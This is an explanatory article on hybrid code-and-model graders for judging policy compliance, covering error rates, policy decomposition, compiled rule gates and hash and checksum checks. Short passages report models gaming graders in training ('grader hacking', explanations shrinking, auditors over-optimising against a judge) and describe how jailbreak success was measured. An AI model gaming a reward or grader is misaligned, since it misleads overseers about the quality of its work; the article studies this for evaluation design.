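# Hybrid rule-based and model-based graders for judging policy compliance

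## What a policy grader does and how its errors are counted

A policy grader is a procedure that decides whether a piece of content complies with a written policy. The content may be a social media post, an advertisement or an AI model's answer. Some graders are ordinary code, such as a search for a forbidden phrase. Others are statistical models trained on labelled examples, or large language models that receive the policy text and return a judgement. A hybrid grader combines code with at least one model. Spam filtering, content moderation and AI model training all use hybrid graders.

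Consider a bank whose chat assistant works under a policy with three clauses:

- (a) The assistant never outputs a payment-card number.
- (b) Any answer about investments carries a fixed risk notice.
- (c) The assistant uses no threatening language, except when it quotes such language in order to report it.

A customer asks about a frightening text message. The assistant replies that the message, "pay by Friday or we will hurt your family", is a known scam, and adds that the bank has blocked the customer's card, 4111 1111 1111 1111. Two graders check the reply. One is a pattern match, code that searches for phrases on a list of threats. It finds "hurt your family" and returns a violation of clause (c). The other, a language model with the whole policy in its prompt, returns "compliant".

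Both are wrong. The pattern match cannot represent who is speaking, so it treats a quoted threat as a threat. The language model interprets the quotation correctly but allows the card number because it belongs to the customer who is reading it, an exception that sounds reasonable but is not in clause (a). The pattern match's overall verdict of "violation" is correct only by luck, since it would be the same if the card number were removed.

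Trained models, as well as word lists, can confuse the use of harmful words with the mention of them. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) links this confusion to many of the cases in which language software wrongly flags counterspeech, meaning replies that quote hateful or false claims to rebut them. Researchers typically collect examples of harmful content by searching for keywords, so a model trained on those examples can easily learn to detect the keyword instead of the offence.

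### Kinds of grader

A content policy states in writing what content its owner allows, forbids or requires, and any exceptions. A grader is anything that returns a verdict or score on whether an item complies with the policy. Anthropic's 2026 engineering guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, sorts graders into code-based, model-based and human.

Code-based graders apply deterministic rules, which always give the same verdict on the same input. A rule might look for a pattern, compare an image's digital fingerprint (its "hash") with those of known images, or confirm that a required sentence is present. Anthropic describes these graders as fast, cheap, reproducible and easy to debug, but brittle when a valid answer takes a form the programmer did not expect. On the CORE-Bench benchmark, a check for "96.124991…" marked "96.12" as wrong. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the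 benchmark. It scored 95% after researchers fixed the grading and other faults in the tasks and ran the model in a less restrictive set-up, so the rigid check accounts for only part of the gap.

Model-based graders include trained classifiers and model adjudicators. A trained classifier is fitted to labelled examples of one fixed policy and returns a score. Changing the policy requires new examples and new training. A model adjudicator is a language model that receives the policy text together with the item, so changing the policy can be as simple as changing the prompt. For example, in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, a paper from Meta, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) join an instruction, a policy P and a piece of content C into one prompt, and the model estimates the probability that C violates P. A threshold turns the probability into a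 verdict. They also train the model on labelled cases, so in practice a grader can have features of both a classifier and an adjudicator.

Model-based graders can handle nuance and free-form text, but Anthropic warns that they cost more than code, can vary from run to run and need calibration against people. Human graders provide the standard for that calibration, but they are slow and expensive. They also disagree with each other, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa can measure how much. Anthropic recommends using deterministic graders where possible, language models where necessary, and people judiciously as a further check.

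A hybrid grader combines deterministic checks with a trained classifier, a model adjudicator or both. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built one in *PROBE* to test whether a flight-booking assistant followed its 20 operating policies. Code checked 16 of them, such as limits on passenger numbers, by inspecting the assistant's replies, its calls to the booking tools and the database. A language model judged the other four, which required interpreting the conversation, for example to decide whether the customer had explicitly confirmed before the assistant made the booking.

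Developers' tools have the same division. OpenAI's *Graders* lists a string check, which tests whether an output equals or contains a reference text; a text-similarity grader; a Python grader, which runs the developer's own code; and a score-model grader, which uses a second model to assign a number within a set range. OpenAI also documents a label-model grader, in which a model picks from a list of labels, some of which count as passing. A "multi" grader combines several results in one formula. Higher scores from OpenAI's graders mean better answers, the opposite of a violation count.

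OpenAI is retiring these tools. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its Evals platform is scheduled to shut down on 30 November 2026, and its remaining fine-tuning customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. OpenAI (2026) recommends that developers move their evaluations to Promptfoo, an open-source tool, and validate any grader they rebuild there, especially one that relies on a language model. Promptfoo's *Assertions & metrics* lists deterministic metrics separately from model-assisted ones, which include both trained classifiers and language models that grade against a rubric.

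### Counting the errors

In grading for violations, a "positive" is an item that the grader flags as a violation. A false positive is a compliant item that it flags, and a false negative is a violation that it does not flag. Recall is the share of violations that the grader flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are violations. The base rate is the share of all items that are violations. The false-positive rate is the share of compliant items that the grader flags, and people easily mistake it for the share of flags that are wrong.

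The difference is large when violations are rare. Take a stream of 100,000 items, 1,000 of them violations, so that the base rate is 1%. Suppose that a deterministic check has 60% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate, and that a model adjudicator has 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate. (These rates are inventions for illustration.)

| Grader | Violations flagged | Violations missed | Clean items flagged | Precision |
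|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic check | 600 | 400 | 99 | 86% |
| Model adjudicator | 900 | 100 | 1,980 | 31% |

A 2% false-positive rate sounds small, but it applies to 99,000 clean items. More than two in three of the adjudicator's flags are wrong.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is nearly useless here. The adjudicator makes 2,080 errors in 100,000 verdicts, so it is 97.9% accurate. A grader that passes everything makes only 1,000 errors and is 99% accurate, even though it catches no violations.

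Precision depends on both the grader and the stream it judges. If violations made up 20% of the stream instead of 1%, the same adjudicator would flag 18,000 violations and 1,600 clean items, and its precision would be 92%. Published precision figures are therefore hard to apply to other settings. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Policy*, tested chatbots on requests that fall under several company policies at once, and used a language model to judge the replies. Measured against human labels, the judge had a precision of 95.2% and a false-positive rate of 4.7%, and it missed 30.4% of the errors. Those figures are consistent only if errors made up more than half of the labelled items. With the same recall and false-positive rate on the 1% stream, the judge would flag 696 violations and 4,653 clean items, for a precision of 13%.

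The judge in *PROBE* had the opposite fault. On a sample of 207 items, people found violations in about 20%, while the judge flagged 77%. Of its 159 flags, 121 were false, and it missed only four violations, so its recall was about 90% and its precision about 24%. The invented adjudicator had similar figures, but for a different reason. Violations were common in this sample, and precision was low because the judge flagged almost three quarters of the compliant items. After seeing this, Mishra and colleagues re-scored all their methods with deterministic rules. An auditor cannot tell from low precision alone whether violations are rare or the grader is bad, so a precision figure needs the base rate beside it.

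A grader that returns a score also lets its owner trade one kind of error for another. Raising the threshold for a violation usually raises precision and never raises recall. The Meta paper therefore reports recall at 90% precision. On one of its three moderation tasks, that recall was only 5%, because the model's scores clustered near 0 and 1, which left few useful places to set a threshold. It rose to 59% when the model made a first decision, answered some narrower questions and then decided again.

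### What the verdict is for

Which error is worse depends on how the verdict is used. Common uses are blocking or removing content, scoring a model in an evaluation, and rewarding a model in training.

When a verdict blocks content, a false positive silences someone who broke no rule, and a false negative lets harmful content through. Moving from the deterministic check to the adjudicator in the stream above catches 300 more violations but blocks 1,881 more clean items, a little over six wrongful blocks for each extra catch, unless a second grader reviews the flags first. A bank might readily accept that ratio to stop leaked card numbers. It would be hard to justify for threats if most of the blocked replies were to customers who had written in to report one. For most clauses, false positives probably do more harm in total because clean items are so numerous, but false negatives do more when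 a violation causes severe harm that nobody can undo.

Britain's communications regulator asks firms to do this weighing explicitly. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) cover software that compares uploads with hashes of known intimate-image abuse. Firms should configure it to strike "an appropriate balance between precision and recall", taking into account how common such images are on the service, what proportion of detections are false and how well the firm's systems catch these false detections. When deciding how many detections people should review, firms should also consider how severe the harm is and how a wrong decision affects the user who posted the image. In September 2026 Ofcom (2026) warned firms that they had only weeks left to put measures against such images in place.

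An evaluation uses verdicts differently, to estimate how often a model breaks the policy. Individual mistakes matter less there than whether they cancel out. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the relation for a judge that marks answers correct or incorrect. Translated into violations, it reads:

measured rate = (base rate × recall) + ((1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

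For the adjudicator this comes to 0.9% + 1.98%, or 2.88%, nearly three times the true rate of 1%. The deterministic check underestimates the rate, at 0.7%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes correcting the measured rate with judge error rates estimated from a human-labelled sample. The correction subtracts the false-positive rate from the measured rate, then divides the result by recall minus the false-positive rate. For the adjudicator, that is 0.88% divided by 0.88, which recovers the true 1%.

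The correction fails when the judge's error rates differ between the models being compared. Suppose model A breaks the policy in 2% of its replies and model B in 1%, but B quotes scam messages more often, so the adjudicator's false-positive rate is 2% on A and 4% on B. The measured rates are then 3.8% for A and 4.9% for B, and the worse model looks better. Correcting both with A's error rates leaves the order wrong. Fiedler found a similar reversal in real data on biology questions, where a correction that used one set of error rates for both models gave a seemingly confident result that ranked the better model as worse. When comparing models, the most harmful errors are therefore those whose rates differ between the models, whether they are false positives or false negatives. For a single model with rare violations, false positives distort the result most.

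In training, the verdict becomes a reward, and the model changes to earn more of it. A false negative that would let one bad reply through a blocking system can therefore teach the model to produce such replies regularly. A model can also quickly learn to neglect whatever the reward leaves out. When Liu and colleagues at Meta rewarded a moderation model for the right final label, its explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and ended as little more than "true" or "false". Adding rewards for the length and quality of the reasoning raised recall on one task from 58% to 71% and precision from 43% to 54%, compared with rewarding only the label and output format. OpenAI calls exploiting a grader's weaknesses "grader hacking"; its symptom is a model that scores well with a model grader but poorly with human experts.

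False positives also do damage in training. The bank's assistant might learn never to quote a scam message, even to a customer who needs to recognise one. But the most worrying error is whichever one earns reward for the model being trained. For an assistant rewarded for complying, that is the false negative. *PROBE* reversed the incentive by training an auditing model to provoke violations in the flight-booking assistant, so false positives earned reward, and its language-model judge produced many of them. Mishra and colleagues report that their auditors over-optimised against the judge, though the effect on the headline result was modest. Trained auditors exposed violations of up to 60% of the policies under the original scoring, and 55% under deterministic rules.

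## Dividing a policy between code and judgment

In the bank example, the pattern match applied code to a clause that needs interpretation, and the language model interpreted a clause that needs none. To avoid both mistakes, the builder of a hybrid grader first breaks each clause into propositions. A proposition is one yes-or-no question about an item, such as "does the reply contain a threat?" (OpenAI's rule-based rewards, which a later section covers, also use propositions but add them up as points.)

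The builder then decides how to answer each question. Code can compute some answers from the available data. Others require interpretation by a model or a person. Still others depend on facts missing from the grader's input, so any grader can only guess.

Whether code can check a clause depends as much on the available data as on the clause's wording. Mishra and colleagues' code could look up flights in the booking database. With only the conversation, the code would have had to rely on the assistant's account of what it had booked.

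### The bank's policy as a formula

The bank's three clauses yield five propositions:

| | Proposition | How to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| C | The reply contains a payment-card number | Code |
| I | The reply is about investments | Judgment |
| N | The reply contains the fixed risk notice | Code |
| T | The reply contains threatening language | Judgment |
| Q | The reply quotes that language in order to report it | Judgment |

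Code can check almost all of clause (a) by looking for digits with the length and checksum of a card number. This check misses a few cases, such as digits written out as words. Code also cannot determine whether a matching number belongs to a real card, since only the issuer's records show that. The bank has to decide whether to treat every match as a card number, and it probably should, to prevent leaks.

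The condition in clause (b) needs judgment, because a reply about saving for retirement may concern investments without using the word. Code can check the clause's requirement with a simple text match. Clause (c) needs judgment twice. To evaluate Q, the grader needs the customer's message as well as the reply, because without it the grader may be unable to tell whether the assistant is quoting anyone.

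The policy then becomes:

violation = C or (I and not N) or (T and not Q)

For the scam reply, C, T and Q are true, while I and N are false. The reply breaks the policy because of C alone. If the assistant leaves out the card number, C becomes false and the reply complies. If the model then wrongly answers "no" to Q, the verdict flips to "violation", and the bank may block a useful warning. With the card number present, the same mistake would make the explanation wrong but leave the verdict unchanged. Testing only final verdicts can therefore miss a faulty proposition.

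The formula can also be wrong. If a reply quotes the scam message and then threatens the customer, T and Q are both true of the reply as a whole, so the formula finds no violation. Clause (c) requires testing each threat separately and finding a violation if at least one was not quoted in order to report it.

Small error rates add up. If a model recognises 95% of threats and answers Q correctly for 95% of the unquoted ones, and the errors are independent, clause (c) catches only about 90% of violations. False positives also add up across clauses, so twenty clauses that each wrongly flag 1% of compliant items, again independently, together flag about 18%.

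### SCOPE: a program made of small questions

Several groups have automated this division. Mazza and Levi (2026), in *SCOPE*, describe a system from the company Plurai that compiles a written policy into a program. The program has three kinds of part:

- *Predicates* are questions with a fixed set of answers, usually yes or no. A small language model answers them.
- *Extractors* are deterministic functions that return a value or a passage from the input.
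- *Composition code*, written in Python, chooses the text for each predicate and turns the answers into a verdict. It can put the same question to several passages in turn, which is what the bank's clause (c) needs.

The small model receives only the predicate and the chosen text, not the policy, so each predicate must include every definition and exception relevant to it. The model returns an answer without written reasoning.

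SCOPE begins with between 39 and 103 human-labelled examples, depending on the task, and a trivial program: one predicate that contains the whole policy. It then repeats this cycle, up to eight times:

1. The program runs on all the examples.
2. An analyser model traces each wrong verdict back to a predicate or to the code, and recommends changes. Each change must rest on the policy text, not on a phrase that happens to occur in one example.
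3. A second model revises the program. It may reword or split a predicate, or move a condition from a predicate into code.
4. Two adversary models write new examples to expose mistakes. One looks for clauses and interactions that the whole program gets wrong, and the other probes a single predicate at a time.
5. A teacher model labels the new examples using the full policy, without seeing the label that the adversary intended. An example joins the pool only if the two labels agree.

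The search ends early if the program reaches 98% on the current pool. It returns the version that scored best on the original human-labelled examples.

The check in the last step is weaker than it looks because Claude Opus 4.8 serves as both adversary and teacher. If it misreads a clause the same way in both roles, the check won't catch the incorrect label. Mazza and Levi acknowledge that a program's correctness depends on the teacher's reading of the policy.

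They tested SCOPE on four tasks:

- *Coaching* (71 test items) audits an automated critic of fitness messages. The answer is "Pass", "Fail" or "Bug", and "Bug" includes a critic that rejects a bad message for the wrong reason.
- *Escalation* (286 items) asks whether a support agent transferred a customer to a human exactly when the customer had raised the same unresolved request at least three times.
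- *Plan* (81 items) asks whether a short research plan, at the end of a very long record of an agent's work, meets three conditions.
- *Tile-match* (124 items) asks which tiles on a financial dashboard a user means. It is hardly a compliance task, though it does test whether a program can handle many candidate answers.

The comparison methods included direct prompting with the policy, and two optimisers, GEPA and MIPROv2, that improve the prompt automatically. CheckEval scores an item by the share of "yes" answers on a checklist, and RLIE combines rules in a weighted regression. Both can return only two-way verdicts. AFlow searches for workflows of several model calls. With GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest model tested, accuracy was as follows (for Tile-match, the score is the average overlap between the predicted and correct sets of tiles):

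| Task | SCOPE | AFlow | RLIE | CheckEval | MIPROv2 | GEPA | Direct prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coaching | 0.85 | 0.83 | – | – | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Escalation | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Plan | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Tile-match | 0.78 | 0.68 | – | – | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.38 |

Across three models, SCOPE came first or tied in 10 of 12 comparisons. AFlow won the other two, but it had the advantage that its prompts could elicit some reasoning. The test sets are small. On Plan, one item changes accuracy by more than a point, so gaps of two or three points mean little. SCOPE's lead over direct prompting on Plan is too large for the small test set to explain.

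The adversaries seem worth including, since removing them lowered accuracy by about four to six points on three tasks, though it did not change accuracy on Escalation.

How much decomposition helps depends on the model. Moving from the weakest model to the strongest raised average accuracy by 0.26 with optimised prompts, but by only 0.09 with SCOPE. Mazza and Levi also ran the programs built for GPT-5.4-nano on open-weight models, and compared the results with those of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reasoned over the undivided policy. With the programs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash averaged about 0.86 across the four tasks, close to the larger models' 0.89 and 0.87, but on Coaching it scored only 0.78, compared with their 0.94 and 0.96.

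The programs cost 9 to 47 times less than Gemini 3.1 Pro and gave more consistent answers. Over five runs on Tile-match, DeepSeek and a large Qwen model with the programs changed their answers on 5–7% of items, compared with 26% for Gemini and 37% for GPT-5.5. But the smaller models also had reasoning switched off, so decomposition may not be the only reason for this.

The search also produced flawed programs. In one intermediate program for Coaching, code checked that a message had fewer than 18 words and only one sentence, and a model judged the other five requirements, such as safety and the absence of judgmental language. One message had two sentences, separated by a full stop. The critic rejected it, but cited "three separate statements joined by semicolons", which did not exist. The right answer was "Bug", but the program answered "Fail" because its code confirmed the violation without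 checking the critic's evidence.

The sentence check itself involved a judgment about meaning. It treated a semicolon as a sentence break, along with any full stop followed by a space and a capital letter, so it would count "Ask Dr. Smith" as two sentences. Code gives the same answer every time, but a person or a model still has to decide what it should count.

For Escalation, one predicate made an exception narrower than the policy did. Under the policy, a customer's turn does not count as a repetition if it adds information that changes the situation. The predicate applied this exception only when the information changed the customer's fundamental need or the underlying problem. In one example, a customer wanted a refund for a blender that had not arrived, then reported that tracking now showed a signed delivery. This changed the situation from a missing parcel to a disputed delivery. But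 the customer still wanted a refund for a blender that had never arrived, so the program counted a repetition and gave the wrong verdict.

### Policies compiled entirely into code

Some systems go further and use no model in the final decision. Most of them govern AI agents by checking each tool call (a request to other software, such as "cancel this booking") before it runs.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a language model to translate each clause into rules whose conditions come from a fixed vocabulary that people prepare in advance. The model does this five times. Deterministic code then repairs or rejects rules that could never work, and keeps the rules that a majority of the attempts produced.

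These checks found structural defects in 29 of 79 candidate rules for an airline and 7 of 53 for a retailer. One retail clause required the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two lookup tools that perform authentication, so no conversation would have got past that step.

A structurally sound rule can still have the wrong meaning. A telecoms policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the compiled rule did the opposite and blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught the error by applying the rules to records of an unguarded agent's runs. The rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in runs that the agent completed successfully.

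The finished gate cut the share of record-changing calls that broke the encoded clauses from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer. Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 fell under two clauses that the compiled rules had left out. The starting figures also depend on interpretation. The airline's rate without the gate drops to 36.8% if one "yes" from a customer may cover several announced changes instead of just one, and anyone who writes a proposition about "confirmation" has to choose between these two readings.

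In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) add an explicit check on meaning. A model translates an agent's instructions into Cedar, Amazon Web Services' open-source language for rules about who may do what. A deterministic "hard critic" looks for invalid syntax, mismatches with the tool definitions and contradictions. A "soft critic", another language model, compares the meaning of the rules with that of the original text. Both critics send corrections back to the first model.

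Mondl and colleagues applied this to an 88-rule policy for agents that handle medical records. Earlier researchers had coded 23 of the rules by hand. In one set of recorded runs on ordinary tasks, the agent tried to change a record in 89 runs, and the Cedar rules blocked all 89. A single rule against all changes would have scored just as well, so the block rate alone does not establish the wider coverage that Mondl and colleagues infer from their block rates. They also did not measure whether the agent could still do useful work. Cedar judges each request on its own, so a rule about the order of actions needs an outside record of earlier actions.

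### What a proof guarantees

A proof can settle one question that tests cannot. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. In Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues' *interwhen* (2026), a language model writes a formal specification of the policy, a verifier that applies it, and a proof that the two agree. If Lean accepts the proof, then for every possible input x:

verifier(x) = specification(x)

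People then need to review only the specification rather than all the code. The proof does not show that the specification captures what the policy's authors meant, or that x accurately describes what happened. The flawed formula for the bank's clause (c), which excuses a threat if the reply also quotes one, could still have a valid proof. The proof also would not help if a model supplied the wrong answer to T or Q.

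Bhat and colleagues tested an agent on telecoms support tasks. It scored 32% without verifiers, 84% with Lean verifiers and 88% with human-validated Python verifiers. Most of the improvement came from checks that were not in the policy. Python verifiers built from the policy alone reached only 42%. Adding rules inferred from records of the agent's behaviour raised this to 71%, and adding checks based on each task's prompt raised it to 88%. In one case, the policy allowed "at most 2GB" of extra data where the task required exactly 2GB, so a proof based on that policy would have certified the wrong rule.

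Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, prove that their decision procedure matches the formal meaning of its rules for every history of events. Unguarded agents made at least 33 calls that the formal policy forbade, and guarded agents made none. But a language-model judge checking for breaches of the original policy flagged 6.5% of episodes in which the guard also explained its refusals, compared with 9.7% of unguarded episodes. An audit found mistakes by the judge, but also requirements missing from the formal policy and faulty records of customers' consent. Two of the formal policy's rules were also stricter than the original, and the guard stopped 164 calls because of those rules alone.

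Sankar and colleagues formalised only what a check on tool calls can enforce. They explicitly exclude harm in the text of a reply, which is most of what a grader of text has to judge.

### What decomposition can lose

A decomposed grader works only if the answers to the small questions determine the answer to the large one. Exceptions are easy to lose, as the blender case shows, and so are the relations between clauses.

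In *RuleSafe-VL*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can recover these relations. Experts divided public policies from platforms such as Meta and YouTube into 93 small rules and labelled 92 relations between them. The relations are of four types, and the bank's policy has three of them. The quotation exception *overrides* the ban on threats, the investment topic *gates* the need for a notice, and the card and threat clauses are *independent*. The fourth type is a *threshold* relation, in which one rule shifts the point at which another takes effect.

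The test had four tasks, three of them scored by Macro-F1, a 0–100 measure that combines precision and recall for each class and averages the classes:

| Task | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Which rules does the item meet? | 69.3 | 91.2 |
| How do the rules relate? | 64.8 | 86.7 |
| Is there enough information to decide? | 64.5 | 88.9 |
| Is the same item judged correctly in every context? (% of items) | 35.4 | 84.2 |

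LLaVAGuard-7B, a model trained for safety moderation, scored 83.7 on recognising rules about visible content but 4.7 on relations. Stronger general models have come out since these tests, so the gap to human experts may have narrowed.

The results are a good reason not to let a model divide a policy unsupervised, but a weak argument against dividing it at all. A model given the whole policy has to work out the same relations, and nobody can inspect how it did so. A person can write those relations into code once and test them.

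More than half of the 2,166 cases lacked a fact about audience or purpose that could change the outcome, and models often failed to notice the gap. On cases that could not be settled from the text, the image or both together, GPT-5.4 scored 10.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 7.4%. Supplying the rules and their relations raised scores on this task by at most 5.5 points, and lowered GPT-5.4's score by 3.8 points. A proposition that depends on such facts should therefore allow a third answer, "cannot tell", and the builder has to decide what happens when that answer is given. When a value is missing, a verifier in *interwhen* abstains and the agent continues, whereas LeanGuard refuses the call.

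Holistic standards are the hardest to divide. If a clause requires replies to be respectful, the builder could ask about insults, sarcasm and dismissive phrases, but a reply can avoid all of them and still be contemptuous. Bhat and colleagues had a similar problem with a vague rule against calling tools before obtaining "the necessary information." Their verifiers applied the rule cautiously and may have blocked legitimate calls.

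Such a clause is probably better kept as one proposition and given to a capable model. SCOPE allows for this, since its search starts from the undivided policy and can return to it. On Coaching with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the strongest of the three models, the search ended with a single reworded predicate, and accuracy rose from 0.87 to 0.93.

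## Writing and testing the deterministic checks

In the bank's formula, code checks two propositions: whether a reply contains a card number (C) and whether it contains the risk notice (N). Code can only test for a proxy, such as a run of digits of a certain length or a particular string of characters, and the builder treats the result as the answer to the policy's question. Barring bugs, a deterministic check is always right about the proxy. Its false positives and false negatives come from mismatches between the proxy and what the policy asks about, which vary with the kind of check.

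| Check | What it decides exactly | What it only approximates |
|---|---|---|
| Word list or pattern | Whether certain characters occur in a certain order | Whether the text means what the policy forbids |
| Exact hash | Whether two files have the same bytes | Whether two files show the same picture |
| Perceptual hash | Whether two fingerprints differ by no more than a set number of bits | Whether two pictures look alike |
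| Checksum | Whether a number satisfies a formula | Whether the number is a real card |
| Required text | Whether a fixed sentence is present | Whether the reader has received the warning |
| Metadata | How old the account is, or how long the post is | Whether the author is acting in good faith |

### Word lists and patterns

The simplest check is a list of forbidden words. A regular expression is more flexible because it can match a pattern, such as "hurt" followed within three words by "family". Spam filters like SpamAssassin add up the results of many such rules, as a later section describes.

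Word lists flag innocent uses. *ModSandbox* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives an extreme example from r/cscareerquestions, a Reddit forum about computing careers, where a rule with the words "IT" and "engineer" caught more than 70% of the posts. The likely cause is "IT", which also matches the pronoun "it" if the software ignores capitals. Facebook had a similar problem when it automatically suspended accounts for not using real names, because its definition of a real name left out Native American surnames such as "Lone Hill" and "Brown Eyes".

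Small changes to a pattern often fix one error but introduce another. A search for "kill" also flags "skill". Matching only whole words fixes that but misses "killing" until someone adds it. No word list will catch "we know where your children go to school", because every word in the threat is ordinary, and adding "school" would flag far more harmless messages from parents than threats.

AI safety researchers encountered both kinds of error when they tested "jailbreaks", prompts meant to make a chatbot answer harmful requests. Early tests often searched replies for refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", and counted any reply without one as a harmful answer. This produced false positives when the chatbot refused in other words or replied with nonsense. It also produced false negatives, such as when a reply began "I'm sorry you're having trouble" and then gave the dangerous instructions.

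Researchers who compared such lists with human labels found that the lists could greatly overstate how successful attacks were. Newer benchmarks grade the whole reply. HarmBench (2024) uses a trained classifier, and StrongREJECT (2024) uses a language model that also scores how specific and convincing the answer is. Phrase matching remains reasonable for counting a developer-written refusal message that the software always inserts word for word.

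### Normalising text before matching

The same text can reach a grader in many forms, so code usually normalises it first, converting the variants to one standard form. A common Unicode conversion, NFKC, turns the wide digits used in some Japanese text into ordinary ones. It leaves a Cyrillic "а" alone, though on screen that looks just like the Latin letter, and catching it takes a separate table of look-alikes. Other steps convert capitals to lower case or delete invisible characters. (Deliberate disguises are the subject of a later section.)

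Normalisation can also create false matches. If the code deletes all spaces, "ask Illinois" contains "kill". If it changes every zero to the letter "o" to catch disguised insults, it corrupts the card numbers that clause (a) covers. Each check therefore needs its own normalised copy of the text, and whoever reviews a hit needs the original.

### Hashes of known files

An exact hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's bytes. For practical purposes, two files with the same hash are identical, so exact hashes give almost no false matches. But they miss a great many copies, because saving an image again at a slightly lower quality changes its bytes and therefore its hash.

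A perceptual hash is designed to survive such changes. One simple method works as follows:

1. Shrink the image to a greyscale grid, nine pixels wide and eight high.
2. Compare each pixel with its right-hand neighbour, and write 1 if it is brighter and 0 if not. This gives 64 bits.
3. Count the bits that differ from the hash of a known image. Treat the two images as a match if the count is at or below a limit.

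The procedure is deterministic, but the limit on differing bits works like a classifier's threshold. Suppose a service compares each upload with a list of one million 64-bit hashes and allows up to 8 differing bits. If the hashes of unrelated images were random, about 280 innocent uploads in every million would match something on the list. With a limit of 4 bits, about 0.04 would, but the service would miss more altered copies. Real images are not random, and pictures with similar layouts have similar hashes, so a builder has to measure the error rate on real uploads. Longer hashes help, such as the 256-bit hashes that Meta's open-source PDQ uses.

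Neither kind of hash can find an unlisted image or correct a mistake in the list. Both also ignore context, so they can't distinguish a news report from a piece of propaganda that contains the same photograph.

### Required text and metadata

Clause (b) requires a risk notice, so strict matching can flag compliant replies, whereas in a check for banned text it can miss violations. If the code requires an exact character match, a curly apostrophe in place of a straight one is enough to fail a compliant reply. If it accepts any sentence containing "risk", it passes replies that have no proper notice. Since the bank's notice is fixed, the code should probably ignore differences in spacing and punctuation but require the exact words. It will still pass a reply that includes the notice and then tells the customer to ignore it.

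Metadata checks use facts about an item or its author instead of the content. Many Reddit communities automatically remove posts from accounts that are new or have little "karma", a score based on other users' votes. The check measures an account's age accurately, but age is a crude guide to intentions. According to Social Media Today, Reddit now describes these thresholds as "invisible barriers" for new users and wants communities to rely on them less. However, the thresholds also help stop people who have just been banned from returning with a new account within minutes. Any threshold that stops such a person also stops a newcomer whose account is the same age, unless another check can distinguish them.

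### The card-number check

For clause (a), the code first looks for 13 to 19 digits, allowing single spaces or hyphens between them. Then it applies the Luhn checksum, which the IBM engineer Hans Peter Luhn devised in the 1950s to catch mistyped numbers:

1. Starting from the right, double every second digit.
2. If the result is above 9, subtract 9.
3. Add up all the digits, changed and unchanged. The number passes if the total is a multiple of 10.

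In the scam reply, the assistant wrote 4111 1111 1111 1111. The 4 becomes 8, seven of the 1s become 2s and the other eight stay the same. The total is 8 + 14 + 8 = 30, a multiple of 10, so the number passes.

Many numbers unrelated to cards also pass the checksum. Whatever the first 15 digits are, exactly one of the ten possible final digits brings the total to a multiple of 10, so one random 16-digit number in ten passes. If the assistant sends 10,000 answers that each quote a random 16-digit order number, the check will raise about 1,000 false alarms.

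A prefix test removes most of them. Visa numbers begin with 4, as do 10% of random numbers. Mastercard numbers begin with 51 to 55 or with 2221 to 2720, and each range covers 5% of random numbers. Together the two networks account for 20%:

| Check applied to 10,000 random order numbers | Expected false alarms |
|---|---|
| 13 to 19 digits | 10,000 |
| Digits and Luhn | 1,000 |
| Digits, Luhn and a Visa or Mastercard prefix | 200 |

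The bank would also have to add the prefixes of other networks, such as American Express, because clause (a) covers every payment card. This would bring back a few false alarms. Testing only for the bank's own prefixes would remove nearly all of them, but would miss a customer's card number from another bank.

These figures assume that order numbers are random. The prefix test would remove all the false alarms if every order number began with 9, and none if every one began with 4. A shop can choose its numbering to avoid the problem. The bank has no control over that numbering, but it can check whether the digits match an order or transaction reference on the customer's account, and exempt those that do.

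Even 200 false alarms may far outnumber the real leaks. If ten further answers contained card numbers and the check caught them all, its precision would be 10 out of 210, or about 5%. Blocking all 210 would withhold 200 answers that contained no card number. Masking the digits would do much less harm, though it would still annoy a customer who needed the order number.

A pattern that tests every stretch of 13 or more digits within a longer number, as some search functions can, causes far more false alarms. A 16-digit order number contains ten such stretches, each with a one-in-ten chance of passing Luhn, so about 65% of order numbers would be flagged. The pattern should require that no digit comes directly before or after the match.

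### Automod: a decade of rules on Reddit

Reddit has used deterministic checks on a large scale through AutoModerator, or Automod. Chad Birch, a volunteer moderator, wrote the tool in 2013, and Reddit built it into the site in 2015. Each rule consists of one or more checks and an action, such as removing the post. The checks can combine words, phrases and regular expressions with facts such as a post's length, the number of user reports or the account's age. Song and colleagues, citing Reddit's figures, report that Automod removed about 103.6 million items in 2021, or 58.9% of everything that moderators removed.

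Moderators value Automod because they can adapt the rules to their own community, predict what a rule will do and explain a removal to the person affected, though predicting a rule's effects is harder than it sounds. In 2019 Shagun Jhaver, Iris Birman, Eric Gilbert and Amy Bruckman published a study of Automod based on interviews with 16 moderators. Venkatagiri (2020), in *The Case of Reddit Automoderator*, summarises what the study found lacking: tools for auditing how well the rules performed, a place to share them, and a better division of work between people and software.

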